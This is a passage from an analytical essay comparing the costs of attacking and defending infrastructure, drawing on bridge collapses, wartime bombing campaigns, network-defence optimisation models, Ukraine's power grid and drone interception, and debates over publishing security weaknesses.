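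Ordinary working conditions already make it hard to use respirators properly. The National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026) reports on a bird flu workshop where a speaker described dairy work as hot, wet and physically demanding, so respirators can cause heat stress. Many people also did not know the difference between a tight-fitting respirator and a loose mask. Fear of a deadly pandemic would motivate people to wear respirators, but it would not solve the problems of fit and moisture.

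Stockpiles also decay. Filters typically last two to five years in storage, and facepieces last five to ten. Replacing a $400 million stock every five to ten years would cost $40 million to $80 million a year, plus the cost of extra filters and warehouses. This is a small sum for a government, but easy to cut in a year without an outbreak.

Biodefence budgets tend to follow the last emergency. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American spending rose from about $700 million that year to nearly $8 billion in 2005. Much of it went on anthrax, and a congressional investigation found in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the national stockpile's budget for a decade. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* says that the main American programme must still spend some of its resources primarily on pharmaceuticals. RAND's respirators and filters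 would cost less than a quarter of the 2005 budget, so what governments choose to buy is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money.

Government funding is also unreliable. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting $361 million, about 36%, from BARDA, the agency that funds medical defences against pandemics and attacks. It also proposed halving the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected most of these cuts, but the health department separately cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. A company deciding whether to build a respirator factory has to allow for this uncertainty.

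Poor countries would find it harder to get respirators. If vital workers made up the same share of the population worldwide as in RAND's estimate, the world would need about 380 million respirators, costing roughly $9.5 billion. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* notes that China and the United States make most of the world's respirators. Both would want to keep them at home during a pandemic, so countries without factories or stockpiles would have to wait, much as they did for COVID-19 vaccines.

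## Bridges: breaking, replacing and keeping traffic moving

Bridges are a favourite example for the saying that destroying is easier than building, although damage to a bridge does not spread as an outbreak does. The saying is true of the structure itself. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which took about five years to build, collapsed in a few seconds on 26 March 2024 after a container ship lost power and accidentally hit it. Six road workers died.

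Maryland officials first expected to replace the Key Bridge by autumn 2028 for less than $2 billion. In November 2025 they raised the estimate to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion and moved the opening to late 2030. By August 2026 crews had largely finished the platforms they will work from, and 2030 was still the target (Gardner, 2026, *The Key Bridge rebuild gets a new workspace*). Demolishing a bridge without hurting anyone is also slow. Parts of the old bridge still stand in the river, and the state plans to demolish them in 2027 (Gardner, 2026, *Maryland finally has a contract to demolish Key Bridge remnants*).

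Some of the money will pay for improvements on the bridge that fell. The Maryland Transportation Authority's *Progress Dashboard* gives the new bridge's clearance for ships as 230 feet, compared with 185 feet before. The estimate therefore overstates the cost of simply restoring what was there.

Pittsburgh replaced the Fern Hollow Bridge much faster. It collapsed in January 2022, also without an attack, because the city had let its steel corrode for years. Several people were hurt, but nobody died. The new bridge opened that December and cost about $25 million. It crosses a wooded ravine with no ship traffic, and the state used emergency powers to start building before the design was complete. The Key Bridge will cost at least 170 times as much and take about seven times as long, so there is no typical cost of replacing a bridge.

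Neither case gives an attack-to-defence cost ratio, because nobody paid to bring the bridges down. They show only what a defender might have to spend.

### Replacing the structure or restoring the crossing

Traffic can often move again long before a new bridge is ready. In May 2013 a lorry accident brought down part of a motorway bridge over the Skagit River in Washington state. Engineers opened a temporary span in 27 days and the permanent one in a little under four months. In June 2023 a tanker fire destroyed a section of the I-95 motorway in Philadelphia, and crews opened a temporary roadway 12 days later.

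A temporary span was not practical in Baltimore, where the river is wide and large ships have to pass. Most drivers use two tunnels under the harbour instead, but lorries with dangerous cargo have to take a much longer route. Salvage crews fully reopened the shipping channel in about eleven weeks, more than six years before drivers will have a bridge again.

A rough calculation puts the cost of the detours well below the cost of the new bridge. About 30,000 vehicles a day used the Key Bridge. If the detour costs each of them $10 in time and fuel, which is a guess, the loss is $300,000 a day, or about $730 million by late 2030. That is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate for the new bridge. Without the tunnels, the daily loss would be far higher and the state would have had to run ferries.

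If an attacker wants to burden a government with a huge bill, the relevant comparison is therefore between his costs and the price of a new bridge. If he wants to stop traffic, it is between his costs and the price of a ferry, a temporary span or a detour. The saying about destroying and building covers only the first comparison. In war the second usually matters more, and the United States tested it at great expense in Vietnam.

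### The bombing of North Vietnam

From March 1965 to November 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. One of its aims was to stop men and supplies reaching the war in the South, so American aircraft repeatedly attacked roads, railways and bridges.

In *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam* (1966), the CIA estimated that the United States spent $6.80 to inflict each dollar of damage in 1965, and $8.70 in the first nine months of 1966. It valued the damage at what North Vietnam would have to spend to restore whatever the bombs had hit.

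| January to September 1966 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Aircraft lost | 480 |
| Cost of flying | 200 |
| Bombs and other munitions | 150 |
| Total cost of the attack | 830 |
| Damage to North Vietnam | 95 |

The cost rose because the Americans were losing more expensive aircraft and flying more missions, and because they had already destroyed many of the best targets. A month later, the CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* (1966) revised the estimates to about $6.70 for 1965 and $9.50 for 1966.

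The ratio leaves out a lot on both sides. The American costs exclude the airmen who died or were captured, and the upkeep of air bases and aircraft carriers. The damage figure covers military as well as civilian property and includes about $25 million of lost harvests, fish catches and exports, although bad weather caused part of the harvest loss. It excludes the dead and wounded, whom the analysts estimated at 16,000 to 21,000 for those nine months.

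The largest omission may be labour. About 220,000 people worked full-time on repair, rebuilding and moving industry and people out of danger, and another 100,000 worked part-time. If the damage figure included none of this labour and a full-time worker's day was worth $1, nine months of such labour would add about $60 million to North Vietnam's costs and lower the revised ratio from 9.5 to about 6. The two sides' costs would be equal only if a day's labour was worth about $14, far more than a North Vietnamese labourer earned.

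The analysts warned against reading the ratio as a measure of the campaign's total effectiveness. A bomb that does $1,000 of damage but stops an army is more effective than one that does $1 million of damage and achieves nothing. North Vietnam also did not have to pay for everything itself, because Soviet and Chinese aid in 1965 and 1966 was worth about five times the damage from the bombing.

### What the bridges cost

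The CIA's figures for bridges alone are even more lopsided. By the end of September 1966, the United States had spent about $101 million and lost 42 aircraft attacking the bridges on its list of fixed targets. Permanently replacing every damaged bridge in the country, including the many not on the list, would have cost $16.2 million. North Vietnam had spent about $2.5 million on repairs and bypasses. The United States had spent at least $6 for each dollar that permanent replacement would have cost, and about $40 for each dollar that North Vietnam spent to keep traffic moving.

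These are rough estimates. The agency had put spending on temporary repairs at $2.9 million a few months earlier, and it can't have fallen since. Even if the true figure was several times higher, the makeshift crossings were good value.

Makeshift repair was cheap and made the attacks largely useless, but North Vietnam's anti-aircraft defences also raised the ratio by making the attacks expensive. Lost aircraft account for about $94 million of the $101 million. The remaining $7 million looks too low, because it includes implausibly little for flying in 1965, but even twice that amount is less than the cost of permanent replacement. Without those defences, attacking the bridges would probably have cost less than rebuilding them. It would still have cost more than the fords and ferries.

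### How North Vietnam kept traffic moving

North Vietnam mostly replaced its bombed bridges with other crossings instead of repairing them. The CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (1966) reports that by the middle of that year bombs had damaged or destroyed 258 bridges, and crews had repaired only 67 of them. Crews had also made 173 alternative crossings, about two thirds of them fords and the rest mainly temporary bridges and ferries. On the roads, the repaired bridges and new crossings together outnumbered the bridges hit, so drivers had more places to cross than before the bombing.

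Most of the repairs for which the analysts had times took between eight hours and two days, and the slowest took a week. Crews made simple repairs with timber, bamboo and rock from nearby. They kept labourers and materials close to the places they expected the Americans to bomb, and they began building some bypasses beside bridges that were still intact. On some bridges they laid the roadway across steel cables at night and removed it at dawn. By November 1966 all the bridge repairs had taken only about 62,000 days of labour, so most of the 220,000 full-time workers must have been busy with roads and other projects.

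Railways were harder to keep open, because trains cannot ford a shallow river. The line south from Hanoi to Vinh was closed to through trains for about eight of the first nine months of 1966. Crews ran shuttle trains between the gaps, and much of the freight moved to roads and boats. Of the two lines that carried most imports, the one from China was closed for only about two months and the one from the port of Haiphong for about one. Both normally ran well below capacity, so they could carry the backlog once they reopened.

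In June 1967, the analysts reported that the North Vietnamese could move more men and supplies than when the bombing began. The CIA's *Evaluation of Alternative Programs for Bombing North Vietnam* (1967) supports this with figures for individual roads. Route 15, a main road towards Laos, could carry 450 tons a day in the dry season of 1966 and 740 tons a year later. Actual traffic fell from about 85 tons a day to about 70. Bombing may have contributed to that fall, but traffic by then used less than a tenth of the road's capacity, so capacity was not the limit.

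Although some routes improved, one important road in Laos had lost about a quarter of its capacity and another had lost 40%. But crews had built more than 400 miles of new road there in 1966, which more than doubled the network. The number of lorries also grew, as North Vietnam lost about 3,400 in sixteen months but imported at least 4,400.

The defenders had spare road capacity because they needed to move so few supplies. In mid-1966, the forces in the South needed only about 20 tons of weapons, ammunition and similar supplies a day from outside the country, since they found most of their food locally. The roads through Laos could deliver about 400 tons a day in the dry season. According to one case study the analysts used, bombing had never reduced a road's capacity by more than about a quarter. A reduction twice as large would still have left several times the capacity needed for what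 the army was sending.

A different bombing campaign might still have worked. For much of the period, American leaders put many of the most valuable targets around Hanoi and Haiphong off limits. In August 1966 the CIA thought that closing all the main bridges, railway yards and ports and keeping them closed would create severe problems at once. By 1967 it was more doubtful, and estimated that the best possible programme would cut the country's capacity to import from 14,000 tons a day to 3,900. Modern industry would stop, but essential civilian and military goods needed only about 3,000 tons a day. Whether such a campaign would have succeeded therefore depends on its aim, since it would have ruined the economy without stopping the war in the South.

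### Why German transport collapsed

Twenty years earlier, bombing had stopped a much better equipped transport system. From September 1944, British and American air forces attacked German railways on a far larger scale than before, and they attacked the canals as well. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study after the war, called these attacks the decisive blow against the German economy.

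German railways loaded about 900,000 wagons in the third week of August 1944. The weekly figure fell to 700,000 by the end of October, 550,000 by late December and 214,000 in the first days of March 1945. An attack on 23 September 1944 closed the canals linking the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, with the north coast and central Germany. In October a collapsed bridge at Cologne blocked the Rhine.

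German engineers were at least as skilled as the crews in North Vietnam and had far more machinery, but their railways lacked spare capacity. German industry ran on coal, which had to travel from a few mining regions to factories and power stations all over the country, in quantities too large to carry through fords or on bicycles. When the railways lost a fifth of their traffic, some factory or power station ran short of coal, whereas a Vietnamese road could lose half its capacity without delaying any lorries.

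Thousands of labourers repaired the Dortmund-Ems Canal, one of the links to the Ruhr, but British bombers damaged it again in November and on New Year's Day. Each new raid undid weeks of work, and crews working on the canal could not clear railway yards. In time the damage accumulated faster than crews could repair it, as with the queue of broken pumping stations in the earlier example.

The damage then began to compound, because locomotives burned coal too. Fewer trains delivered less coal to the railways, which could then run even fewer trains. According to the Survey, the railways' coal stocks fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half days' supply in February.

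Alfred Mierzejewski put this failure to distribute coal at the centre of his history *The Collapse of the German War Economy* (1988). Germany was also losing territory, fuel and workers as armies closed in from both sides, so nobody can say exactly how fast the railways would have failed from bombing alone. But the early fall in traffic is strong evidence of the bombing's effect, because it began within weeks of the heavier attacks and months before Allied troops crossed the Rhine in force.

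### The Kerch Bridge

After seizing Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, Russia built the Kerch Bridge, a 19-kilometre road and rail crossing to the peninsula, at a reported cost of about $3.7 billion. The bridge opened to cars in 2018. Ukraine attacked it in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and Russia repaired it each time.

| Attack | Partial service | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The same day | Road about 4½ months, railway about 7 months |
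| July 2023 | Within about a day | Road about 3 months |
| June 2025 | Within hours | No long closure |
| November 2026 | Trains within a day, no road traffic | No date |

Until November 2026, repairs largely kept up with the damage. In the roughly four years after the first attack, the road was below full capacity about 15% of the time, not counting short closures. Ukraine's attacks had little lasting effect on whether the bridge stood and carried cars.

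Vigil Consilium's *The Kerch Bridge lost its road arch* (2026) points out that Russia had kept lorries and fuel tankers off the bridge for years. If this was a precaution against another attack, as seems likely, the threat of attack removed much of the road's military value even after engineers had repaired it. That loss is part of the cost of guarding the bridge, along with inspections, patrols and air defences. There are no reliable public figures for what Russia spends on guarding or repairing the bridge, so nobody outside the Russian government can calculate a ratio of attack costs to defence costs.

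On 17 November 2026, Ukraine destroyed an arch and a span of the road bridge. It was the worst damage so far, and the debris blocked the shipping channel, according to Meduza's *‘We do whatever we want with what’s ours’* (2026). Three days later, Russian officials could not give even a rough repair date. Any estimate of the attack's cost would have to include the weeks of preparatory strikes, and arguably the three earlier attacks that failed to close the bridge for long.

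The railway, which runs on a separate structure, survived. Trains were running again the same day, and the authorities sent foot passengers to the ferries (Cook, *How Crimea Bridge Attack Hampers Putin’s Ukraine War Effort*, 2026). Another attack two days later stopped the trains again, though witnesses saw no damage to the railway arch (Meduza, *Train traffic across Crimean Bridge suspended after another Ukrainian strike*, 2026). The Insider's *Ukraine attacks Kerch Strait Bridge for third time in a week* (2026) also describes the further damage as limited.

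In early December the road was still closed. The war blogger R.G. Cruise (2026), in *Putin's Bridge*, writes that most of the heavy ferries have been sunk or damaged and that only pontoons remain of the bridges into northern Crimea. If he is right, the Russian garrison depends on a damaged railway and one highway through occupied Ukraine. Crimea would resemble Germany in 1944 more than North Vietnam in 1966, because the attacker is breaking the substitutes as well as the bridge. But an army needs far fewer supplies than a coal-fired economy, and three weeks is too short to tell whether supplies are running out.

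### Why terrorists have left American bridges alone

Wars show what a state can do with missiles or a fleet of bombers. In peacetime a government mostly worries about small groups, which have rarely attacked bridges in the United States. Allison (2022), in *Deadly Detours*, asks why terrorists have attacked bridges and tunnels in other countries but not in the United States.

Allison finds several explanations in case studies of foiled plots. Counter-terrorism measures stop some plots. Terrorists also believe that bridges and tunnels are strong, well protected and expensive to attack. Many would rather kill a lot of people than break a structure.

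The case of Iyman Faris, an Ohio lorry driver who plotted against the Brooklyn Bridge for al-Qaeda, fits the first two explanations. He looked at the bridge, decided that its security and structure made the plan unlikely to succeed, and told his contacts so in a coded message. He pleaded guilty in 2003. In 2012 the FBI arrested five men who had tried to blow up a bridge near Cleveland. The explosives, supplied through an undercover operation, were fake.

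Foiled plots are selective evidence, though, because they leave out people who considered attacking a bridge but dropped the idea without telling anyone. There are also few of them, so it is hard to separate the effect of good policing from that of bad planning. The belief that bridges are hard to destroy deters attacks only as long as people hold it, and cheaper drones could change what a small group thinks it can do.

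Allison's main explanations don't include repair, which makes sense for this kind of attacker, since someone who wants to kill people does not care how soon traffic moves again. Fast repair is a better deterrent against a saboteur who wants a long closure, such as an agent of a hostile state. The scarcity of attacks on American bridges is therefore reassuring about terrorism, but it is weak evidence that a country could withstand organised sabotage.

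### When repair beats attack

How often an attacker has to strike depends on how many crossings he has to keep closed and how long each one stays closed. Suppose a river has ten crossings, each able to carry 100 tons a day. An army on the far side needs 70 tons a day, which one crossing can carry, so the attacker has to close all ten. A city in the same place needs 700 tons a day, so it runs short once four are closed. If each repair takes *T* days, keeping *n* crossings closed takes *n/T* successful attacks a day.

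| Successful attacks needed | Repair in 2 days | Repair in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| To cut off the army (10 closed) | 5 a day | 1 every 3 days |
| To leave the city short (4 closed) | 2 a day | about 1 a week |

The hardest case for the attacker takes almost forty times as many attacks as the easiest. North Vietnam was close to the hardest, because its needs were tiny, it had many crossings, and repairs often took a day or two. Germany was closer to the easiest. The table also assumes that repair crews always keep up. If they have to cover more sites, each repair takes longer, and the attacker needs fewer attacks to keep the same number of crossings closed.

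Repair therefore beats attack when a makeshift crossing can carry essential traffic and costs less to open than to close again. Anything that makes attacks more expensive helps, including anti-aircraft guns and detective work. Defenders have a strong advantage in peacetime because saboteurs risk arrest at every bridge, whereas a wartime air force can return every night.

A defender can keep traffic moving and still face a huge repair bill. If saboteurs had brought down the Key Bridge, drivers would be using the same tunnels they use now, but Maryland would still owe more than $4 billion for a new bridge, so an attack meant only to cost the state money would have been very successful.

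## Which links to protect, duplicate or be ready to repair

The loss from a broken bridge depends on how much of its traffic the other crossings can carry. Suppose three bridges over a river can each carry 1,000 vehicles an hour, and 1,800 vehicles an hour need to cross at busy times. If one bridge fails, the other two can carry 2,000, so all the traffic can still cross. If two fail, the last one carries 1,000, and 800 vehicles an hour cannot cross.

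Adding a fourth ordinary bridge removes the shortfall, because an attacker who can destroy two bridges leaves two standing, whichever he chooses. If one of the existing three were made indestructible instead, he would destroy the other two and the shortfall would still be 800.

| Vehicles an hour unable to cross | One attack | Two attacks | Three attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 0 | 800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
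| One bridge indestructible | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Two bridges indestructible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fourth bridge | 0 | 0 | 800 | 1,800 |

Building a fourth bridge is better than protecting one when there are two attacks, but worse when there are four. Protecting two bridges works against any number of attacks, so it is the best choice if it costs less than a new bridge and makes both bridges indestructible, though few real measures do.

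The owner could also store a temporary span. Like the spare parts for the pumping stations, it could be used at any of the sites, and reopening one of the two fallen bridges is enough to end the shortfall.

### Three moves: invest, attack, reroute

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, turned this reasoning into a general method. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, describe a game with three moves:

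min (w in W) max (x in X(w)) min (y in Y(w, x)) f(y)

- The defender moves first and chooses an investment plan *w* from W, the plans it can afford.
- The attacker sees the plan and chooses an attack *x* from X(w), the attacks still open to him. He picks the one that does the most harm.
- The operator sees the damage and chooses *y*, the best way to run what is left. The cost f(y) could be unserved vehicles, hours of delay or homes without power.

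The analyst first works out the best rerouting for each combination of plan and attack. He then finds the worst attack on each plan and chooses the plan with the least harmful worst case. With two attacks on the three bridges, the worst case is 800 if the owner protects one bridge and 0 if it builds a fourth.

The usual alternative is to give each target a risk score by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Alderson and colleagues object that a fixed chance of attack makes no sense against an opponent who reacts. Once the defender protects the bridge with the highest score, an attacker has more reason to choose another, so the scores are out of date.

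Scores also don't show how losses combine. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2015) demonstrate this in *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* with an invented fuel network of two depots and fourteen customers. Moving a barrel along one link costs $1, and failing to deliver a barrel costs $10. The undamaged network costs $25 to run. Losing the most damaging single link raises that to $33. Losing the most damaging pair, which does not include that link, raises it to $62 because it cuts off five customers.

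The defender can protect a link for one unit of money or build a new, indestructible one for two. With four units to spend, the best plan against two attacks is to build two new links, while the best plan against five is to protect four existing ones. Against three or four attacks, the defender should build one link and protect two, but the new link goes in a different place in each case, so no single ranking of the links gives the best plan for every number of attacks.

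Governments still rank infrastructure, because they have to choose what to work on first. *Sustainability and resilience-driven prioritisation for restoring critical infrastructure after major disasters* (Kopiika, Di Bari and colleagues, 2025) develops a scoring system for bridges in conflict zones and applies it to ageing bridges in Ukraine. Such a score can account for alternative routes and is much easier to produce than a model of a whole country's traffic. But a bridge that is unimportant today may become vital if a nearby bridge is destroyed, so officials would have to recalculate the scores after every loss or repair.

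### What the method recommends for a large highway system

Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing and Improving the Operational Resilience of a Large Highway Infrastructure System*, applied the method to the main roads, bridges and tunnels of an American metropolitan region. Their model has 133 links and 834,200 vehicles on a normal morning. It estimates the time to drive along each link as

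free-flow time × (1 + 0.2 × (4/3 × flow / capacity)^6)

Compared with an empty road, a journey takes only about 2% longer at half capacity, about twice as long at full capacity, and more than four times as long at 20% over capacity. Closing a bridge therefore does little harm if the detours are half empty and a great deal if they are nearly full.

In the model, a damaged bridge is unusable until crews repair it, which takes from one year to more than five. A damaged ordinary road keeps half its capacity, because drivers can use nearby streets, and crews repair it within a month. Anyone whose journey would take more than six hours stays at home, which counts as six hours of delay.

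If the links are closed for only one morning, the worst single loss adds 29% to total travel time. Losing another bridge, only eighteenth on the list, adds 4%. Losing both adds 43%, rather than the 33% you get by adding the two separate increases, because each is part of the detour for the other.

Alderson and colleagues then added up the extra travel time over five years of mornings, allowing for the real differences in repair time. The table gives the totals after the worst possible attack, if the defender has chosen the best bridges to protect.

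| Bridges fully protected | One link lost | Two lost | Three lost | Five lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 41% | 44% | 51% |
| One | 17% | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| Two | 4% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Three | 1% | 3% | 5% | 7% |

If an attacker can destroy only one bridge, protecting the most important one achieves almost nothing, because losing the second most important is nearly as bad. If the attacker can destroy two, protecting either of these bridges halves the extra travel time, because the attacker can no longer destroy both. The most important bridge is the best one to protect when the attacker can destroy only one, but the second most important is the better choice when the attacker can destroy three or more.

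The most useful result is that combining protection with faster repair can limit losses more than protection alone. Alderson and colleagues divided the five years into four periods and let the defender spend one unit to remove one period from a bridge's closure. Fully protecting the three bridges in the bottom row of the table would take ten units, and the worst loss of five links would then add 7%. With the same ten units, the best plan fully protects one bridge and cuts the closure of four others to a month and another to a year. The worst attack then adds only 3%.

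The study's prices are artificial, since cutting two years from a closure costs the same as cutting eleven months. It also leaves out trains, buses and ferries, and assumes that drivers choose the routes that are best for everyone. Its model of ordinary traffic is realistic, though, as all ten of the worst traffic spots on an official list are among the model's 24 most congested stretches. The result is a good reason to estimate the cost of faster repair before spending the whole budget on stronger bridges.

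### Grids and cables

Some breaks in power grids and undersea cable networks also do little damage while others do a great deal, but the parts are harder to replace. A large transformer can take more than a year to build and deliver. Repairing a broken cable means waiting for one of a few dozen specialised ships. Alderson and colleagues report that analysts have used attacker-defender models to study both systems.

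A country with several cables on different routes can often reroute its traffic within seconds if one breaks. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and the repair took about five weeks. Satellite links carried a little traffic in the meantime.

A network's resilience depends on its shape as well as its number of links. Chung, Sardak and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Robustness and Resilience of U.S. Strategic Highways*, contrast roads, which form a mesh, with air routes, which run through a few hubs. Random failures do little damage to an air network, since most airports are small, but an attack on its hubs does a lot. Ukraine's power grid, which Russia has been attacking, has a similar weakness because it depends on a few big power stations and substations.

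### Ukraine's grid under attack

Russia aimed 300 missiles and more than 7,000 drones at the facilities of Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national grid operator, between 1 January and 24 February 2026, according to OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026). Ukraine has lost half of its energy infrastructure since 2022, representing 70% of its pre-war capacity, according to Hobhouse's *A resilience turbocharger* (2026). He describes the grid last winter as "one strike away from collapse".

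Ukraine has tried all three remedies. According to the Atlantic Council, it has protected equipment with blast walls and reinforced enclosures, on the assumption that some attacks will always get through. The strongest protection is slow to build. By February 2026, Ukrenergo had put one substation in an underground bunker and was working on another, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*.

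Russia has responded much as the attacker in the model would. Ukraine has protected its largest transformers fairly well, so Russia now attacks the smaller switches and relays around them, which also take a long time to replace (Katola, 2026, *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs*).

In Ukraine, small, scattered generators have survived much better than large power stations. New Energy World quotes an International Energy Agency finding that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of the country's centralised generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity. Part of the gap probably reflects Russia's choice of targets, since hitting a rooftop solar panel with a missile removes very little capacity. Scattering generators is useful for the same reason, because it forces an attacker to spend more for each megawatt removed. The percentages still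 overstate the benefit to a city, because a small generator can't replace a large power station, and many of the small generators are newer and have faced fewer months of attack.

More generators also don't help if their electricity can't reach users. Attacks on lines and substations can cut off customers while plants are still running, says the head of the power company DTEK, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). Batteries and generators next to a hospital or a waterworks avoid this problem. By September 2025, Ukraine had imported more than €2.5 billion worth of batteries, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Lessons from last winter*.

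In Ukraine, trained crews with spare parts have restored damaged substations and lines within days instead of months (bne IntelliNews, *Ukraine’s wartime grid offers ten lessons in energy resilience, IEA says*). This probably did a lot to prevent a collapse last winter. But each spare part can be used only once, and Hobhouse reports that the destruction has depleted stocks. At the start of September 2026, Ukraine's preparations for the winter were 47% complete (Helme, 2026, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*).

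Since then, attacks seem to have outpaced repairs, as they did on Germany's railways in 1944. Ukraine's energy ministry counts more than 1,000 strikes on the sector since September, and a military analyst says they are overwhelming the country's capacity to repair the damage (ABC News, 2026, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*). Repeat strikes damage equipment before crews finish repairing it (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*). The energy minister says Russia is also striking the crews, and Ukrenergo extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for 4 December (Vivdych, 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*).

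In the three-move game, the operator can finish repairs without being attacked again. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle say they model single events, "not full-scale war". In Ukraine, the attacker can strike again before repairs are finished, so the value of spare parts depends on how well air defence protects the people installing them.

### The price of stopping a drone

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds as the Geran, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000. A modern Patriot missile can shoot one down but costs about $4 million, while a Ukrainian interceptor drone costs about $1,000, according to Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*. If every Patriot hits, the attack-to-defence cost ratio is about 0.01, which strongly favours attack. If only one interceptor drone in four hits, stopping a Shahed costs $4,000 on average and the ratio is between 5 and 12.5, which favours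 defence.

At those prices, the 7,000 drones aimed at Ukrenergo would have cost Russia $140 million to $350 million if all were ordinary Shaheds. Shooting them down would have cost $28 billion with Patriots or $28 million with interceptor drones, not counting radar, crews and launch sites. The United States and its allies faced this cost difference in March 2026, when they used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*).

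The advantage did not last. In *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), the Ukrainian outlet Texty reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May, after which Russian launches fell. Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine shot down a smaller share.

Russia's first jet-powered drone flies at 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, about twice as fast as the old model, and the new models cost several times as much (Meduza, 2026, *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones*). Stopping one costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). If "several times" means four, a jet drone costs $80,000 to $200,000. The ratio of drone cost to interception cost is then at least 40 with the cheapest interceptor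 and at most 0.05 with the most expensive missile. Defence could be cheap here too, but Ukraine still has to produce enough of the new interceptors.

By late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). At that rate, Russia has to launch about 2.2 drones to get one through. If Ukraine shot down 90%, Russia would have to launch ten, and each hit would cost four and a half times as much. President Zelenskyy says captured documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. He is not a neutral source, but the figure would fit Russia's shift to more expensive drones.

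As with vaccines, defence can be worth buying even when it costs more than the attack. Suppose a drone that gets through has a one in ten chance of destroying equipment worth $5 million. Stopping it saves $500,000 on average, so it is worth paying $100,000 to stop it, even if the drone cost only $30,000.

### Planning for the worst case

The model assumes that attackers know everything, which real attackers do not. Alderson and colleagues accept this, but argue that nobody can check a guess about an attacker's intentions or intelligence, so it is safer to prepare for the worst. They add that an accident or a storm could break the same links. Russia's change of targets suggests that the assumption is fairly close to the truth for a state with satellites and years of practice. It is much too pessimistic for a small group, which may not know which two bridges matter most.

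The worst case is more useful for deciding where to spend than how much to spend. Suppose each missed crossing in the three-bridge example costs $20 and there are four busy hours a day. Losing two bridges then costs $64,000 a day, or about $47 million if they take two years to replace. If a fourth bridge costs $6 million a year in interest and upkeep, it is worth building for this purpose only if the chance of losing two bridges is above about 13% a year. A temporary span that reopens one crossing within a month would save about $45 million. If it costs $500,000 a year to keep ready, it is worth having if that chance is above about 1.1% a year.

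This is a serious objection to redundancy built only for defence. It is weaker when the spare capacity is also useful every day. For example, a fourth bridge would be useful if traffic were growing, and a hospital's battery would be useful if it stored cheap electricity at night.

Spare links can also fail together. Suppose four bridges each have a 1% chance of being closed at any time, independently of one another, and closing three or more would leave too little capacity. The chance of a shortage is then about one in 250,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a flood has closed all four, the flood is about 250 times as likely to cause a shortage as independent closures are. A fifth bridge beside the others would make almost no difference, because the flood would close it too.

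Cables have the same problem when they share a stretch of seabed. In December 2006, an earthquake off Taiwan broke several at once, and ships took about seven weeks to repair them. Spare transformers can also become unavailable all at once if they are stored in one warehouse, or if they all need the same type of switch and nobody has it in stock. Different routes, designs and suppliers cost more than identical ones, but without them a single weakness may put every copy out of use.

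## When publishing a weakness helps the defender

Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so someone who finds one can threaten millions of machines at once. The program's makers can protect all those machines with one patch, but only if they know about the flaw. Most security researchers who find a flaw practise coordinated disclosure: they tell the makers privately, give them weeks or months to prepare a patch, and then publish.

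Other fields are more secretive. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. At the time, AI researchers were using arguments from computer security to justify publishing programs that could write fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments held outside software.

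Peter Swire, a legal scholar, argued in 2004 that openness suits open-source software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and outside programmers help fix them. An army does not publish the location of its land mines, because it has little to learn from outsiders. In 2010 Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel considered when governments should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power stations. They concluded that it depends on how likely the terrorists are to know already and how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

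### What attackers gain

Publishing a weakness makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered it themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers often add that a rival group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason to publish, since every group in a field could say the same. They want each group to ask what decision it would like the whole field to adopt. This is good advice where a field can agree on a rule, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week whatever she does.

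To benefit from a paper, attackers must also find it, understand it and be able to use it. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useful only to people with money, equipment and a lot of related knowledge. Even defensive research can help an attacker, because the design of a detection system may show how to avoid it.

### What defenders gain

Defenders also benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. A warning is valuable when a researcher has found one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is a single, obvious way to misuse a technology.

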